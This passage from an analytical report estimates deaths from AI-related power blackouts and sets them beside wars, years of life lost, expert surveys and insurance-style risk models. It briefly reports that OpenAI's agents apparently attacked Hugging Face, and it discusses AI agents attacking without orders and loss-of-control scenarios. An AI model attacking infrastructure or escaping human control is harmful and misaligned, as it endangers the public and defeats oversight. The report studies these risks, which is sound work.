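| 900 | 13 million | 95 million | 28% |
| 6,300 | 74 million | 306 million | 90% |

The last row shows the death rate implied by the claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year. That rate is about 6,300, or 700 times the rate in Spain, although the simple formula gives only 2,500. A rate of 6,300 is more than twice the rate in the simulated Phoenix heat wave, and it would have to last a year instead of five days.

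Death rates in real disasters help in judging the other rows. Americans normally die at a rate of about 25 per million per day, so 90 extra deaths per million per day would bring the total to nearly five times the usual number. The disputed early surveys of eastern Congo imply about 130 excess deaths per million per day during some of the worst years of the war. Estimates for North Korea's famine average between 4 and 22 over the whole period. A rate of 90 for a year is therefore possible in a society that has largely broken down. A rate of 900 would be about seven times the rate in eastern Congo, and it is hard to see how a country with large grain stores and some surviving government could sustain it for a year.

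### Which assumption matters most

This table starts from the week-long blackout that kills 6,300 people and changes one input at a time to show which assumption matters most.

| Input | Range tried | Deaths | Highest toll divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate, within the range of recorded blackouts | 1.5 to 30 | 1,050 to 21,000 | 20 |
| People without power | 10 million to 340 million | 630 to 21,000 | 34 |
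| Average time without power | 1 day to 1 year | 900 to 330,000 | 365 |
| Death rate, including hypothetical values | 1.5 to 900 | 1,050 to 630,000 | 600 |

Duration matters most if the death rate stays within the range seen so far. If the death rate can rise to 900, it matters more than duration. The ranking depends on the ranges chosen, which are partly a matter of judgement, but the number of people affected matters much less in both cases.

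A long outage is also the most likely reason for the death rate to rise, so deaths from short blackouts are far easier to estimate than deaths from long ones. If the whole United States lost power for a week at 30 deaths per million person-days, the top of the range for Texas, about 71,000 people would die. That is still fewer than in a major war, and the rate would have to reach 42 to match one. For a year-long blackout, the estimates run from 190,000 deaths to 95 million when barely plausible rates are included.

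### Wars with similar tolls

The next table sets each blackout beside a war. All the shares are of the US population.

| Blackout | Deaths | Share of population | Deaths per month | War for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people for a week | 6,300 | 0.002% | All within about a week | A typical war between states, by battle deaths alone |
| The same, with extreme heat | 10,000 to 52,000 | 0.003% to 0.015% | All within about a week | Fewer than ACLED's minimum count for Sudan, 59,000 |
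| Half the US for 90 days | 138,000 | 0.04% | 46,000 | Sudan, probably more than 100,000 violent deaths |
| All of the US for a year | 1.1 million | 0.3% | 93,000 | Iran–Iraq, 0.64 to 1.25 million direct deaths |
| The same, at ten times the rate | 11 million | 3% | 0.9 million | Half to three-quarters of the First World War |
| The same, at a hundred times the rate | 95 million | 28% | 8 million | More than the Second World War |
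| The 90 per cent claim | 306 million | 90% | 25 million | No war has come close |

Several of these comparisons understate the deaths from war, because some of the war tolls leave out indirect deaths, which the blackout tolls include. A war with 6,300 battle deaths would usually kill more people in total than a blackout with 6,300 excess deaths.

At the Spanish rate, a year-long blackout across the United States would kill about 93,000 people a month, more than the monthly average for any of the eight major wars since 1945 in the earlier comparison. The Korean War came closest, with up to 81,000 deaths a month. Russia and Ukraine together have lost about 16,000 soldiers a month. But the United States has a much larger population than most countries at war. About 255,000 Americans die in an ordinary month, so the blackout would raise monthly deaths by a little over a third.

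Measuring deaths as a share of the population makes countries of different sizes comparable. If everyone loses power, the share who die is roughly r × T, whatever the country's size. At the Spanish rate of 9 deaths per million person-days, a blackout would kill 0.33 per cent of the population in a year. The war in Ukraine has killed about 0.5 per cent of the two countries' combined population, and the war in Yemen has killed about 1 per cent of Yemenis, a share the blackout would take about three years to reach.

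The war in Tigray killed 5 to 10 per cent of the region's people in two years. For a blackout to kill 5 per cent in one year, r would have to be about 140, slightly above the rate in eastern Congo. Even the blackout that killed 1.1 million people would kill a smaller share of the US population than several recent wars killed in the places where they were fought.

### Years of life lost

War looks even worse compared with AI-related failures if we count years of life lost instead of deaths. The breakdown below uses Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimates for Spain and rough assumptions about remaining years of life, based on ordinary life expectancy.

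| Age | Excess deaths in three days | Assumed years lost per death | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 18 (−25 to 59) | 30 | 540 |
| 65 to 84 | 50 (−38 to 140) | 12 | 600 |
| 85 or over | 99 (6 to 190) | 5 | 495 |

That comes to about ten years of life lost per death. García-García and colleagues estimated that 94 of the 147 excess deaths were among people aged 65 to 84, and the average would be about the same even if everyone else who died was older.

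On this assumption, the 1.1 million people killed in the year-long blackout would lose about 11 million years of life. If the average soldier killed in Ukraine would have lived another 40 years, the soldiers killed in that war have already lost at least 34 million years, although the war has killed fewer people. Young children who die lose even more years each. The model of Yemen's war estimated about 226,000 indirect deaths, mostly of young children. If three-quarters were children who would have lived another 60 years, the children alone lost about 10 million years, nearly as many as the 1.1 million people in the blackout.

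Ten years of life lost per death may be too high an estimate for a short blackout, because many of the dead were already very ill. If the dip in Spanish deaths later that week was real, more than half of the 167 people lost only a few days of life, and the average loss falls to about four years.

An average of ten years of life lost per death is probably too low for a long blackout. Once people start drinking contaminated water, infants die as well as old people, which happened in Iraq in 1991. If a fifth of the dead were small children who lost 70 years each, the average would rise to 22 years. Younger adults also have accidents in the dark. In Portugal, Konstantinoudis and Riou found 25 more deaths than expected among men under 65 (interval 7 to 42), though they say this could be due to chance.

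A measure that gives an old person's death less weight than a child's is useful alongside the death toll, because two disasters that each kill 100,000 people can do very different damage to families and a country's future, depending on the victims' ages. Many people would reject this weighting, however.

### Failures inside wars, and failures that start them

An AI-related failure may be part of a war, in which case it makes little sense to ask which was worse. The failure's contribution is the difference between the war's death toll with it and without it. Suppose a war would kill 300,000 people anyway, and an AI-assisted attack cuts off 30 million people for 90 days. At 9 deaths per million person-days, the attack adds about 24,000 deaths. If the rate triples because repair crews cannot work under fire and aid cannot get in, it adds about 73,000. The attack therefore makes the war 8 to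 24 per cent deadlier.

A failure could also start a war. Among wars that kill at least 100,000 soldiers, about half kill more than 370,000. If a week-long blackout that kills 6,300 people had a 1.7 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 370,000, that risk would add about as many expected deaths as the blackout caused. If the war killed ten million, a chance of 1 in 1,600 would add about the same number.

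There are no data for estimating that chance. States have so far responded to cyberattacks on infrastructure mostly with accusations and sanctions. But a government whose cities have lost power may have to decide within days whom to blame, and OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If an AI agent attacked without any government's orders, the attack could look like a rival's. For short blackouts, this risk could matter more than any plausible error in the death rate.

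### What experts expect

The main expert surveys of AI risk do not estimate deaths from infrastructure failure separately. The largest recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

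The experts considered 24 risks, but each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each level was defined by descriptions of ten kinds of harm. This table shows three of the ten for the top two levels.

| Level | Deaths | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
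|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Up to 1 million | Regional to national collapse, such as several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Continental to global collapse, such as several countries without power | $100 billion or more |

For the category that includes cyberattacks, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21 per cent (interval 15 to 28 per cent) if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and 12 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective measures.

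Those percentages are a poor guide to the chance of a million deaths. A harm could count as catastrophic for its financial cost alone, so a blackout that cost just over $100 billion would qualify even if it killed only 6,300 people. The Iberian blackout of 2025 left two countries without power and killed perhaps 167 people. An outage that killed 138,000 people would be only "severe" if judged by deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

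The study's estimates don't separate blackouts from other dangers either, because the same category covers biological and autonomous weapons. Its ratings of how vulnerable each part of the economy is also group utilities with shops, transport and warehouses. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. One participant warned that AI failures in national security "could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences", and a blackout might start a war this way.

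The percentages may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than people with a good forecasting record do. But the survey ended before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, which might have made the experts more worried.

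The Forecasting Research Institute has run a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Saeri and colleagues report that its estimates and those of a related project put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The tournament's estimates can't be compared directly with those for a catastrophe killing one million people, despite the large gap, because its threshold was about 800 million deaths. Even the deaths of 90 per cent of Americans after a blackout would fall short of that threshold, so the tournament's estimates don't measure the risk of a collapse confined to one country.

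In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated how likely AI, war and other disasters each were to directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten.

| Cause | Estimated chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.0007% to 0.7% |

The categories overlap, since a war caused by AI or fought with it could count under both. One forecaster explicitly included AI-powered wars in their estimate for AI. The 10 per cent and 23 per cent figures therefore don't cover entirely separate risks, and readers can't tell from the table how much of the 10 per cent involves infrastructure.

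The solar storm estimate comes closest to measuring the risk from infrastructure failure alone, because such a storm would kill mainly by disabling electrical equipment. The forecasters put the chance of a storm at least as large as the one in 1859 at 4 to 11 per cent per decade. They could only narrow the chance that such a storm would kill a million people to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. That range spans a factor of a thousand, compared with less than three for the chance of the storm itself. Estimates based on blackouts have the same problem, since the size of a very long failure is easier to imagine than its death rate.

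By the ladder's arithmetic, the whole United States would have to lose power for nearly 11 months to reach a million deaths at the Spanish rate. That makes a low estimate reasonable for solar storms, but it would be a mistake to apply the same 0.2 per cent to AI because an attacker, unlike a solar storm, can deliberately strike again during repairs and time the strike to do the most damage.

### From scenarios to numbers

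Analysts of infrastructure attacks usually estimate financial losses rather than deaths. *UK Govt. Warns on Growing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), a blog post, quotes a summary of the Lloyd's scenario in which 93 million Americans lose power. The summary includes a prediction of "a rise in mortality rates" but no number. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of the organisation's reports, includes one on the cost of global cybercrime and another on computer worms that damage data.

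*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate disasters that have never happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a second team, of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process. This is meant to avoid what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, which is inferring future risks only from past experience. The ladder of blackouts is open to this criticism because its basic death rate comes from a ten-hour outage.

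The mathematics is standard in insurance. The total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_K

where K is the number of disasters and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average loss is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss in each. Suppose a country expects the week-long blackout once in 100 years and the year-long one once in 10,000 years. At the Spanish rate, the first causes an average of 63 deaths a year and the second about 110. If the longer one had ten times the death rate, its average would be about 1,100. As with wars, the rare giants could account for most of the deaths.

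Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method can also restrain excessive pessimism, because a detailed scenario shows how many things have to go wrong. The 90 per cent claim, for example, holds only if food, fuel, safe water, rationing, foreign aid and migration all fail. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all six failing would be less than 2 per cent. The true figure would be higher because a lack of fuel would hamper almost everything else, but an underwriter would still have to assess each possible failure.

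The paper's main example is a real exercise in which a US government insurance programme gave companies the time and exact location of a fictional terrorist attack in Atlanta. The programme asked them to estimate property damage, lost business and the cost of compensating workers. For workers' compensation, they could assume that the only losses were medical expenses. The programme therefore did not ask companies to estimate deaths, even in this unusually detailed exercise.

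*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from attacks by multiplying the number of groups that might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The calculation is done first for attackers with little or no AI. Experts then estimate how much AI would change each number, using evidence such as a model's score on a hacking test. Because every estimate is uncertain, a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

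Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars when they apply their method to cyberattacks, but the same calculation works for deaths. Suppose ten groups each attempt a very large grid attack once a decade, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and kills 6,300 people. The average would be about six deaths a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and made each one five times as likely to succeed, the average would rise to 63. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time through cascading effects, so it may be unsuitable for a series of outages that gradually weakens a country.

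Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) examine cases in which people lose control of an AI system. They plot 12 scenarios from earlier research by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for severity, and give no probabilities. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can still contain, and their highest covers human extinction. An infrastructure collapse that people eventually contained would belong in the middle category whether it killed 6,000 people or 95 million.

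*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best available method for modeling AI risk, although European rules require AI companies to use it. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear power, where a 1975 study of American reactors traced serious accidents back to the failures of individual parts and gave each failure a probability. This approach works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

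An AI-related blackout lies between the two cases. Engineers know a lot about how pumps, transformers and hospital generators fail, so they could estimate much of the damage with the older methods. They have far less evidence for predicting what an AI agent would do with access to a control room, or how many people would die in the tenth week without power.
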